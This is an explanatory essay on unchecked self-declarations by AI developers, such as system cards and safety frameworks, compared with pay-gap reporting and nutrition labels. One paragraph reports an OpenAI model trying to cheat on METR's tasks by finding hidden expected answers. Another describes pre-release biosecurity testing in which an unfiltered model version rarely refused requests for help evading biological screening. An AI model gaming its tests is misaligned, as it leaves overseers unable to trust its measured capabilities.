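# Unenforceable self-declarations as a governance tool for AI developers and deployers

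## What is a self-declaration that nobody enforces?

A self-declaration is a statement an organisation makes about its own product, conduct or plans, without outside confirmation. Food makers print the sugar content of a biscuit on the packet, and app developers list the data their apps collect. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish accounts of what their models can do, how the models should behave and which safeguards apply. Lawmakers and industry bodies often ask for such statements instead of sending inspectors, partly because the organisation that makes a product usually knows most about it. Many self-declarations are unenforceable, because nobody checks them or nobody can punish a false one. Much of what the public knows about the most powerful AI systems comes from unenforceable declarations.

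OpenAI supplied a typical example in November 2026, when it released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The same day, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on their tests and safeguards. One of the dangers OpenAI tests for is "AI self-improvement", roughly the ability to do the work of building better AI. It grades such dangers against thresholds, including High and Critical. OpenAI reported that Astra had met the High threshold for self-improvement and that Sol "does not reach the High threshold" (quoted from the card in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

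OpenAI wrote the threshold, picked the tests and judged the results, so a reader cannot easily check whether the sentence about Sol is true. Trying Sol on some programming work gives little more than an impression, and reading the card more closely helps only so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and rarely lets outsiders tell whether the conclusions apply in other settings or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025) adds that developers usually didn't explain how they got from a score to a verdict, and that they published results that often looked strong and then called the model safe.

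Test conditions can matter a great deal. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure an earlier OpenAI model on METR's own software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as finding a hidden set of expected answers. Two honest testers could have published quite different numbers for the same model. So the sentence about Sol may well be true, but a reader couldn't tell if it were false.

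### The documents and who writes them

A *frontier model* is, loosely, one of the most capable AI models. Brundage and colleagues apply the term only to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Google DeepMind uses the term slightly differently, for its own most powerful models, which may be less capable than the best in the field.

A *system card*, also called a model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, capabilities, risks and safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses the two names interchangeably. One such report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is more than ninety pages long and covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, with separate parts on safeguards against misuse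 and on testing by outsiders.

While a system card reports on one model, a *frontier safety framework* covers a developer's models in general. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what the developer will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. To set a level, the company works out the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the minimum set of capabilities it would need to cause harm in those ways. A *behaviour specification* is a developer's published account of how its model is meant to behave, such as which requests it should refuse or whose instructions it should follow when two people disagree.

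The *developer* is the organisation that builds a model, and the *deployer* is the one that puts an AI system to use. OpenAI is both. A bank that runs its customer service on somebody else's model is only a deployer, and most of what it knows about the model comes from the developer's declarations.

Few members of the public read these declarations, but intermediaries such as journalists, researchers, rating groups and buyers read them and act on them for others. For example, a research centre at the Norwegian laboratory Simula compared an Anthropic system card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The aim, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, without evaluating the models directly. Such a review can expose a vague or incomplete declaration, but it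 cannot establish that a clear and complete one is true.

### Facts, promises and checks

Some self-declarations are *declarations of fact*, about what is already the case, such as a model's test results or the data an app collects. Others are *declarations of intent*, about what an organisation or its system will do, such as pausing development at a risk threshold or refusing certain requests.

The older field of product certification has a similar distinction. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the field's vocabulary, "verification" means confirming that a claim about past events or existing results is truthful, while "validation" means confirming that a claim about future use is plausible. Nobody can confirm today that a company will halt a training run next year. An outsider can at most judge whether the promise is credible and later check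 whether the company kept it. The company may also change the promise in the meantime. Google DeepMind (2025) announced one version of its framework in September 2025 and in April 2026 added a new class of threshold, "tracked capability levels", in certain domains. Revision is often sensible in a fast-moving field, but a reader has to know which version was in force on a given day before calling anything a breach.

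Promises can also depend on factual claims. A framework may commit a developer to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, but the developer decides whether the model has crossed it. If its tests understate what the model can do, the promise is never triggered, and the developer has not formally broken it. This is why the sentence about Sol is important, though it is short. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) calls this type of statement a "threshold-absence" claim and lists it alongside claims that safeguards are adequate or that the remaining risk is small. All of these claims mix fact with judgement, whereas a test score is a plainer fact and easier to check.

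For self-declarations, *verification* means a check by someone other than the author, using evidence the author did not select. The evidence condition is needed because a company can hire an outsider and show them only its best results. ISO/IEC similarly treat an outside body's work as the organisation's own if that body acts on the organisation's behalf and under its control. Many real checks are hard to classify. METR tested the OpenAI model with its own tasks, which is a good part of verification. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

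*Outside testability* is the degree to which a stranger can check a declaration using only the product, without the company's help. It can be lower than it looks. Before the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity group, several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, without the separate filters that normally surround the model, that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. A stranger testing only the versions with full safeguards would have seen only refusals, and could not have learned that the filters were responsible for nearly all of them.

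### What a rule can require and punish

People often speak of disclosure rules as if they were all one thing. A rule may do any of the following, and many rules do only one or two:

- require an organisation to file or publish a declaration;
- have somebody check whether the declaration is true;
- punish a false statement;
- punish a broken promise.

If a rule only requires a company to file a declaration, any document with the right headings satisfies it. A rule that penalises false statements gives the author a reason to be careful, though a weak one if nobody checks. A ban on false statements does not automatically cover broken promises, because a company can sincerely intend to pause at a threshold and then change its mind when a competitor reaches it first. ISO/IEC use the word "declaration" only for an organisation's own statement that it has met a specified requirement, and add that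 such a statement does not by itself provide any legal guarantee. Any penalty has to come from a contract or a law.

A declaration can be unenforceable for two reasons. Sometimes no rule forbids the false statement or broken promise. For example, a company that posts an address for reporting security flaws and then never reads the mail has usually broken no law. In other cases a rule does forbid it, but nobody can prove the breach, or nobody with the power to act is willing to.

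California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has features of the second situation. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a large developer faces civil penalties for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement or failing to comply with its own framework. On paper, the law has three of the four items in the list above, but it lacks a routine outside check. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, so a reader who suspects a false statement may find the relevant paragraph blacked out.

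The evidence can be hard to reach even inside the company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could later find the affected traffic without going back to the raw transcripts. The public learned of the gap when Anthropic disclosed it in an August 2026 risk report. Even with a law against false safeguard claims, an outsider could not have found the exception during those eleven months by using the public product.

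### Six kinds of declaration

Unchecked statements were in use before AI companies adopted them, and the older kinds make useful comparisons. Nutrition labels are the most familiar. App privacy labels are summaries that developers write for Apple's and Google's app stores about the data their apps collect. A security.txt file is a short text file on a website that tells anyone who finds a security flaw where to report it. Vendor fact sheets are written answers that sellers of AI products give prospective buyers about matters such as training data, testing and known weaknesses. The entries below are simplified because rules differ from country to country.

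| Declaration | Must anyone file it? | Does anyone check it? | Penalty for a false statement? | Penalty for a broken promise? | Can a stranger test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition label | Yes, by law in many countries | Sometimes, by sampling food on sale | Yes | Hardly applies: the label states facts | Yes, in a laboratory |
| App privacy label | Yes, under app store rules | Only in part | The store can demand a correction or remove the app; consumer law may apply | Much the same | In part: data leaving the phone is visible, its later use is not |
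| security.txt | Usually not | Rarely | Usually none | Usually none | Largely: anyone can write to the address and wait |
| Frontier safety framework | Yes for large developers in California; voluntary in many places | Not routinely | Yes in California | Yes in California | Barely: most of the promised conduct happens inside the company |
| Behaviour specification | Usually not | By the developer, and by outsiders who choose to | Only under general law on deceptive claims | Only under general law | Largely: anyone can put requests to the model and compare |
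| Vendor fact sheet | When a buyer insists | By the buyer, if it has the skill and access | Through contract or misrepresentation law | If the contract makes the promise binding | In part: a buyer can try the product but cannot see how the seller trained it |

Legal backing and testability do not go together among the six declarations. A security.txt file has almost no legal backing, yet a single email can test much of it. The frontier safety framework carries penalties for both falsehood and breach, at least in California, but is the hardest of the six for an outsider to test. Behaviour specifications are declarations of intent, but anyone can start testing them on the day they are published, because they describe how a product is meant to act and the product is available to try.

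### What it would mean for a declaration to work

Someone who says a disclosure rule "works" may mean any of four outcomes. The easiest to measure is whether organisations *file* the declaration, which takes little more than a count. Checking whether the declaration is *accurate* is harder, because it requires an independent source of evidence, such as a laboratory analysis or a record of network traffic. Measuring whether *conduct changes* is harder still. Companies change their products for many reasons, so the researcher needs a comparison with what the organisation did before, or with similar organisations that had nothing to declare. The hardest outcome to measure is whether *harm falls*, for example whether people eat better, lose less private data or suffer fewer attacks.

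A declaration can succeed on one of these and fail on the next. A company can file a false declaration, or an accurate one that doesn't change its conduct. It can also improve its conduct without reducing harm, if the improvement addresses the wrong risk. At least in principle, a false declaration can also lead to better conduct, since a company might overstate its safeguards in public and then build them out of embarrassment.

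Anthropic's filters are an example of how much each step requires. An outsider can easily confirm that the company published its risk report, but largely has to trust that its account of the gap is accurate and complete. Anthropic did change its conduct, but the gap closed in April 2026, about four months before the report came out, and one cannot tell from the order of events whether the prospect of having to report the gap sped up the repair. To look for harm, Anthropic had a model search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate test attacks. Finding out whether any of those 62 worrying conversations helped someone do damage would take a different kind of evidence.

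## Why would an unchecked statement change what a company does?

A company that expects no check is tempted to write whatever makes its product look best. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently gave a reason to expect honest disclosure even where no law requires it. As Hotz and Xiao summarise the result, firms that know their own quality have strong incentives to disclose it if buyers can verify the disclosure and disclosing costs almost nothing. For AI developers, the main difficulty is meeting the verification condition.

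### When silence gives a company away

Suppose four AI developers, numbered 1 to 4 by the quality of their models, sell to buyers who pay according to the quality they expect. Each developer knows the quality of its own model, but buyers know only that there is one model at each level. If nobody discloses anything, buyers treat every model as average, at 2.5. Developer 4 loses the most from this, so it publishes its test results. Buyers then lower their estimate for the other three models to 2, and developer 3 does better by publishing too. That lowers the estimate for the remaining two to 1.5, so developer 2 publishes as well. Only developer 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its model's quality from that silence. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

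Unraveling stops early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose publishing proper results costs a developer 0.6 on the same scale. Developers 4 and 3 still publish, but developer 2 would be left with 1.4 if it published, and it gets 1.5 by staying silent alongside developer 1. Unraveling also stalls if buyers don't notice who is silent, or if they think a silent firm may not know its own quality. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, ask why sellers in real markets don't voluntarily disclose in this way and whether governments should then make them.

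The argument also works only if buyers can check the claims. Developer 3 published a 3 because it could not pass itself off as a 4. Without that constraint, all four developers would say "4", and buyers would learn to ignore them and go back to rating everyone at 2.5. The best developer would suffer most, since buyers couldn't tell its true statement from the other three, and it would have less reason to spend money on being a 4. A law that only requires everyone to make a statement doesn't help. It ends silence, which was one of the things that informed buyers in this market.

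### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that a sender can make without expense or penalty and that nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. These ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer.

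In a standard example, a model's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A buyer wants to rely on the model exactly as much as its quality deserves, and the developer wants the buyer to rely on it 0.1 more than that. The buyer can't trust exact reports, because a developer whose model is worth 0.5 would say 0.6. But the developer can credibly say "weak" for anything below 0.3 and "strong" for anything above it. A buyer who hears "weak" relies on the model at 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "strong" relies on it at 0.65. A developer whose model is worth 0.2 would like the buyer to rely on it at 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly says "weak". If developers wanted 0.25 or more of extra reliance, the buyer could learn nothing even from these two words.

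MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* describes two extremes. The sender can reveal the whole truth if sender and receiver want the same thing, but the receiver learns nothing from the message if their interests are directly opposed.

The four developers in the earlier example are close to the worst case, since each wants the highest price whatever its quality. Real developers and buyers have more interests in common. A developer gains little from a hospital that buys its model for a task the model can't do and then complains in public, so a warning against using the model to calculate drug doses is fairly believable even without a check. A general assurance of safety is less believable, because nearly every developer would like buyers to accept it. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for self-improvement deserves somewhat more trust than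 its statement that Sol did not. This reasoning has limits, though, because a High rating also advertises a capable model.

### When lying pays

Most declarations fall somewhere between cheap talk and fully checkable statements. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied this middle ground, where a sender can lie but has some reason not to. He names several such reasons: somebody may check at random and impose a penalty, faking the evidence may take time and money, and people may simply dislike lying.

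A rough version of the calculation fits on one line. A firm misstates when

*g* > *pL* + *c*

where *g* is what the firm gains from the false statement, *p* is the chance that somebody detects it, *L* is what the firm loses if that happens, and *c* is the firm's own cost of lying, which it pays whether or not anyone finds out. Suppose a developer expects an extra $2 million in sales from overstating its safeguards. Detection would cost it $10 million in penalties and lost customers, and faking the supporting material costs $0.2 million. Lying pays as long as 2 is greater than 10*p* + 0.2, so honesty becomes the better choice once *p* reaches 18%.

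If the only loss is a fine of $1 million, certain detection means a total cost of $1.2 million, against a gain of $2 million. The firm lies, pays the fine and keeps the difference. With the same *g* and *c*, the chance of detection needed for honesty depends on the loss as follows:

| Loss if caught (*L*) | Chance of detection at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| $1 million | None: lying pays even if detection is certain |
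| $2 million | 90% |
| $10 million | 18% |
| $36 million | 5% |
| $180 million | 1% |

Audits raise *p*, and the table suggests that even infrequent audits can deter lying if the loss is big enough. The formula is crude. It assumes that a firm decides purely on average outcomes and knows its chances of being found out, and it covers only deliberate falsehoods, not honest mistakes or statements too vague to be false. It also doesn't show that *g* depends on the audience. If nobody reads a declaration, the firm gains nothing by lying in it, but a truthful declaration does little good either.

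Promises also have a timing problem. A developer gives up almost nothing on the day it publishes a pledge to pause at a risk threshold, but the gain from breaking the pledge comes later and could by then be far larger than anyone expected when writing it.

Moderate lying costs don't make claims fully truthful either. In Kartik's model, the sender almost always claims to be somewhat better than it is, and the best senders bunch together at the highest claims, where there is no room left to exaggerate. Readers expect the exaggeration and discount for it, so on average they are not fooled. But they discount honest statements too, so a company that reported its true quality would look worse than it is. As lying costs rise, claims move closer to the truth.

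### Pressure without an inspector

If a declaration is unenforceable, *L* no longer includes an official fine, and *p* no longer includes the chance that an official inspector catches a lie. Other people can still catch a company that lies and hurt it, and some effects of a declaration don't depend on anyone catching a lie.

Someone has to measure a number before a company can report it. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) reports that when American legislation forced chief executives to sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some said the requirement made them focus on their total pollution for the first time. This could have happened even if no outsider had read the reports. A developer that has to state how often its model helps with dangerous requests must likewise run some sort of test, and its managers may not like the result.

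The signature also matters because it puts a named executive's reputation at risk, which raises both *c* and *L* for the person best placed to insist on accuracy. Without a signature, a false statement is attributed only to the company, and everyone who worked on the document can assume that somebody else checked it.

Employees often know whether a statement is true, and once it is public they can cite it when they challenge managers. An engineer who thinks a launch is too early can point to the company's own framework, which is easier than arguing from personal unease. Lewis Silkin's *Gender pay gap reporting enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, warns that published figures that don't match workplace reality undermine trust and can turn up in employees' legal claims. But staff may keep quiet to protect their jobs, and in a large company few of them have all the relevant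 information.

Rivals have the skill to spot a false technical claim and a commercial reason to expose it, unless they make similar claims themselves. Journalists and other intermediaries can question a claim without proof that it is false, and a company may make accurate statements to avoid awkward questions.

A customer who suffers a loss can also sue years later and use a dated, written statement as evidence, even if no regulator ever looked at it. This risk can push a company's lawyers towards accuracy, but it can equally push them towards wording that nobody could prove false.

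A company may change its behaviour even if almost nobody reads its statement. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, reviewed research on the psychology of disclosure and concluded that it often has little effect on the people who receive the information but significantly changes the behaviour of those who provide it, sometimes for the worse. Their review discusses the "telltale heart effect", in which disclosers tend to overestimate how closely others are watching. The name comes from Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who thinks the police can hear his victim's heart beating under the floor. The effect seems likely to fade for a company that publishes year after year and hears nothing back.

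### From a statement to a response

Fung and colleagues studied eighteen disclosure policies, from restaurant hygiene grades to corporate accounts, and drew from them what they call an *action cycle*. It runs like this:

1. An organisation discloses information.
2. Users notice it, understand it and change their view of the product or the organisation.
3. Users act differently, for example by buying something else.
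4. The organisation notices the change and works out the reason for it.
5. The organisation changes its product or conduct.

The cycle can fail at any step. In their terms, a policy has *effects* once users change what they do, but it is *effective* only if the organisation's response advances the policymakers' aims. Their example is a shopper who reads a nutrition label and switches to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, a change that may not lower the risk of heart disease.

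Users act on information only if it is valuable to them, fits the way they already make decisions, and is understandable. Los Angeles restaurants post a letter grade at the entrance, where people decide whether to go in, and the grades are familiar from school. American employers have to post data sheets about hazardous chemicals in the workplace, but one study cited by Fung and colleagues found that workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained. Even workers who understand the sheets may be unable to act on them because they have no other job to go to.

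The later steps can fail just as easily. A food company may blame falling cereal sales on a competitor's advertising when the real cause is that shoppers are reading the label. Carmakers take three to four years to design a car, so they can't respond quickly to poor rollover ratings. Fung and colleagues examined eight policies closely in their book and judged that only two, corporate financial reports and restaurant hygiene grades, had become highly embedded in the decisions of the organisations that disclose.

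Managers also sometimes make improvements before anyone has reacted to a declaration, because they expect customers or investors to react badly. The declaration may therefore change what a company does even if the reaction its managers feared never comes.

When Fung and colleagues analyse how users respond, they assume that the information is accurate. This gap in the cycle matters a good deal for AI. An unchecked declaration may fail before the cycle begins or, worse, may complete it and send customers to the company that exaggerated most.

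### The case that disclosure usually fails

Some legal scholars doubt that mandated disclosure works even when the statements are true. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) examined rules that require lenders, doctors or sellers to give people standard information before they make a decision. They found several hundred such statutes in three American states, and concluded from the empirical literature that mandated disclosure chronically fails. In a later summary, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

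Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure often fails because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must identify a real problem, decide that disclosure is the best remedy and say clearly what companies should reveal. Companies must interpret the rule, collect the data and present it properly, often against their own interest. Readers must then find the document, understand it and use it to make a better choice. Most people would rather not study loan terms at all, and they face dozens of other disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure can displace better regulation, because a legislature that has required a notice can say it has dealt with the problem.

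A response in The Regulatory Review to the pair's later book objected that they overreach and ignore many situations where mandatory disclosure does seem to work. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success* makes a point that is probably more useful for AI, which is that disclosures with static aims and those with dynamic aims need different tests. A disclosure with static aims should help people choose among the products already on sale, while one with dynamic aims should lead sellers to improve their products. If borrowers don't understand their loan documents, that is strong evidence that the disclosure fails its static aim but weaker evidence that it fails its dynamic one, since a few alert buyers or journalists might be enough to get a seller to improve the product.

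The complaint about overloaded readers is somewhat weaker here, because hardly anyone expects ordinary users to read a ninety-page system card before opening a chatbot, but the warning about displaced regulation still applies. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* found, from case studies, that environmental rules forcing companies to produce information often fail to change behaviour. Persuasion and market pressure did not drive the improvements that occurred, and rules that worked through legal mechanisms showed the most promise.

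### Britain's pay gap figures

Britain's gender pay gap rules offer an unusually good test because employers must file figures that nobody audits. Regulations passed in February 2017 require employers with at least 250 staff to publish each year the percentage difference between men's and women's mean and median hourly pay, similar figures for bonuses, and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale. The figures appear on the employer's website and on a government site where anyone can compare employers. They don't adjust for occupation or experience, so an airline whose pilots are mostly men will report a large gap even if it pays male and female pilots the same.

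A director or other senior officer usually has to confirm that an employer's gender pay gap figures are accurate, as Personnel Today's *Tackling suspect gender pay gap data* explains, but there is little enforcement behind that confirmation. The regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, planned from the start to pursue employers that published nothing and to check accuracy only if it had the capacity, according to Pinsent Masons' *Fines, convictions and reputational damage await businesses that fail to comply*. Lewis Silkin found through a freedom of information request that, for the reporting deadlines from 2023 to 2025, the Commission sent 1,886 warning notices to employers that had failed to report, but opened no investigations and imposed no fines. It wrote to 30 employers about accuracy in 2024 and to 42 in 2025, out of roughly 11,000. Lewis Silkin also argues that the Commission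 may lack the power to enforce the rules, because the duty to report is in separate regulations and not in the Equality Act itself.

The figures contain errors. *Wage responses to gender pay gap reporting requirements* (Blundell, 2021) cites a statistician's estimate that 10 to 15% of employers made mistakes in their first reports, and notes that a suspicious number reported a median gap of exactly zero. The Commission told critics that the suspect data it had looked into came from mistakes rather than attempts to mislead (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Lack of sanctions for co's risks making "mockery" of gender pay gap*). That may be right, but a regulator that looks mainly for statistically odd figures is unlikely to catch an employer that submits false but plausible ones.

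Before the rules came in, there was almost no sign of unraveling, since even employers with small gender pay gaps mostly didn't publish them. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 855 private and non-profit employers in which only a third had ever calculated their gap and 3% had made it public. Small employers may still choose whether to report, and fewer than 600 a year do, which is less than 0.1% of them.

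Publishing probably changed what employers did. Blundell compared pay at employers just above and just below the 250-staff line, before and after the rules took effect. Both groups faced the same economy, so a change only above the line probably came from the rules. He found that the gender pay gap narrowed by 1.6 percentage points, from a starting point of 8.6, mainly because men's wages fell relative to those at the smaller employers. Duchini, Simion and Turrell had studied the same rules separately and reached consistent results, and the two teams then merged their work.

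The merged study covers employers with 200 to 300 staff from 2013 to 2021. It groups them by their size in 2015, so a firm that shrank after learning of the threshold stays in its original group. The rules closed about 19% of the initial 16% gap in hourly pay, as women's pay rose by 3 percentage points relative to men's. The change came entirely from men's pay, which ended up 2.9% lower than at the comparison firms, while the average effect on women's pay was roughly nil. Men's pay grew more slowly because their bonuses grew less and they got fewer promotions, but it was not cut.

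Both studies draw on the same official pay survey, so they are better read as one piece of evidence than as two. That evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Blundell and colleagues found no effect when they tested false thresholds at other firm sizes, which is reassuring. But the estimate for the pay gap loses statistical significance in some versions, for example when they widen the comparison to firms within 100 staff of the threshold or sort firms by their size in 2014. The slowdown in men's pay holds up in all of these versions, but it shrinks and becomes statistically insignificant once the estimate also counts the effect of people joining and leaving.

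The design benefits from taking its pay data from the official survey rather than from the employers' own declarations. Researchers who looked only at the published gaps could not easily tell whether an employer had changed its pay or got better at presenting it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (2021) reports a study that compared the first two years of reporting and found a narrower gap only among firms with 250 to 499 employees.

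Publicity seems the most likely reason for the change, though the evidence for this part is weaker. Newspapers named the worst performers. Blundell and colleagues found that firms with a reported gap one standard deviation larger (a typical amount of variation between firms) ranked about 9 or 10 places lower, out of 1,342, in polls of how women and workers saw companies. Firms that spent heavily on advertising appeared to close up to 34% of their gap and other firms none, but the difference between the two groups could be chance. In Blundell's own survey of about 1,800 workers, over half the women said they would accept 2.5% less pay to avoid the employer with the largest gap in their industry. People don't always do what they say in a survey, but an employer might reasonably worry about those answers.

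Results abroad are mixed. Blundell and colleagues point to Austria, where employers showed pay figures only to their own staff and researchers found no effect on the gender pay gap. Danish firms also shared their figures only internally, but the gap there shrank, again because men's pay grew more slowly.

So a declaration can change conduct even if nobody audits it and nobody has ever paid a fine. But British employers had a legal duty to file, and they got a letter if they didn't. They also all had to use the same formula, so a newspaper could rank them quickly. Frontier AI developers mostly choose their own tests and thresholds, so a journalist who wanted to rank their declarations would first have to decide what to compare.

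The employers also chose the cheapest way to improve the ratio they had to publish. They held back men's pay, which saves money, rather than raising women's. Blundell and colleagues conclude that such transparency rules can narrow the pay gap at limited cost to firms, but may be a poor way to make women better off.

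## What did nutrition labels change, and who could check them?

Food makers, like British employers reporting their pay gaps, have to publish a standard set of numbers. Anyone who doubts a food label can buy the product and have a laboratory test it, whereas outsiders can't inspect an employer's payroll. Researchers have studied food labels for much longer than pay gap reports, and have measured how labels affect what people buy and what food makers put in their products.

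### How the American label works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first required nutrition labels in 1973, but only on foods with added nutrients and foods sold with a nutrition claim. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 extended the requirement to nearly all food the agency regulates. According to FDA's *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998), the maker is responsible for the figures and may choose how to work them out. The agency recommends laboratory analysis, but some makers use software to calculate the figures from the recipe. FDA "does not pre-approve labels for food products", so a food can go on sale before any official has seen its label.

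Any official check comes later. FDA staff sample domestic and imported food under a standing programme, set out in FDA's *Domestic and Import NLEA, Nutrient Sample Analysis, and General Food Labeling Requirements* (2010). They take 12 packs of a product from 12 randomly chosen shipping cases and analyse them as a single mixture. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Title 21*, a food is "misbranded" if the mixture contains over 20% more calories, fat, sugar or sodium than the label declares, and selling misbranded food is an offence. In FDA's example, a label that declares 6 grams of fat per serving fails because the laboratory finds 8 grams, though it would have passed at 7.

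Makers may overstate these nutrients within reason. For vitamins, protein and fibre, the food must instead contain at least 80% of the declared amount if the nutrient occurs naturally, and all of it if the maker added it. The law therefore mainly penalises errors that make a product look healthier than it is. But a company that knows its biscuits contain 7.2 grams of fat could still print 6 and pass, with no margin for variation between batches.

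### Salad dressing

Supermarket salad dressing offers a test of unraveling, in which the best firms disclose first and buyers infer that those that stay silent are worse. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) combined label information with checkout data from before and after the 1990 law took effect. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not, so unraveling had started as the theory predicts but stopped partway. Fat content still varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and shoppers couldn't tell which of them had more fat. Once labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

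The voluntary labels were not entirely voluntary, because the 1973 rules required one on any bottle advertised as low in fat, though no firm had to make that claim. The fall in sales is the more useful result, since it suggests that buyers can learn something new from a compulsory declaration even where firms already had a cheap and believable way to disclose. But it covers only one product, and it doesn't show whether makers changed what they put in the bottle.

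### Shoppers and recipes

The broadest evidence comes from Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, who pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. The studies covered labels on packages, menus and supermarket shelves. Some of the main estimates were:

| Outcome | Change with labelling | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
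| Calories people consumed | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Vegetables people ate | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

The calorie estimate is the best supported, but many of the studies did not assign labels at random. Restaurant studies often measured a single meal, and some people who ate a lighter lunch may have eaten more at dinner. *Front and center* (2018), a summary from the team's own university, Tufts, adds that too few studies had looked at obesity or related conditions to show whether labels affect health. Researchers often use models to estimate those effects. One for England, *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies*, assumes that the effect of labels on shoppers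 stays constant over time, because there is no evidence on how it changes.

The results on recipes are more striking but much less certain. The trans fat figure comes from only three studies, and the true effect on sodium could be close to zero. Shangguan and colleagues found no significant change in the calories, saturated fat or sugar in products, although few studies had checked. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior author, pointed out that trans fat and sodium are additives, which makers may find easier to change than the fat or calories that come with the main ingredients.

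There is also evidence that the American law made some food less nutritious relative to products it didn't cover. Moorman, Ferraro and Huber (2012), in *Unintended Nutrition Consequences*, compared regulated and unregulated products using two large samples across 30 product categories. The nutritional quality of the regulated brands fell relative to the others, while their taste improved. Makers may have competed on flavour because they expected shoppers to assume that food with healthy figures would taste dull. The finding prompted a published debate, *Commentaries and Reply to "Unintended Nutrition Consequences"* (2012), and one quasi-experiment is not enough to support a firm conclusion. INFORMS's *Study Finds New Nutrition Labels Inadvertently Hurt Competition in Food Industry* (2005) describes an earlier study by Moorman's team at Duke University, which found that a higher percentage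 of firms with small market shares left food categories after the law took effect in May 1994.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Moorman and colleagues looked at overall quality after the original label was introduced, while the large trans fat estimate concerns one harmful ingredient. A label may also have less effect once it has been on packets for years. Muth, Karns and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children*, tracked packaged foods popular with American children from 2012 to 2014 and found only limited evidence that the foods became healthier.

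### How much of the trans fat story belongs to the label?

FDA issued its trans fat labelling rule, *Food Labeling; Trans Fatty Acids in Nutrition Labeling* (2003), in July 2003, and food makers had to comply from January 2006. Muth and colleagues report that makers then changed many recipes to reduce or remove trans fat. In Canada, 13 of 18 margarines in one study contained less trans fat after labelling became compulsory.

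But the label was only one of the pressures to cut trans fat. The Washington Times (2007) described campaigns by consumer groups, fast-food chains that were switching oils, and rules in New York City and Philadelphia that forced restaurants to phase trans fat out. The estimated effect of labelling in a simple before-and-after study, like the one on Canadian margarines, will include some of the effects of these other pressures.

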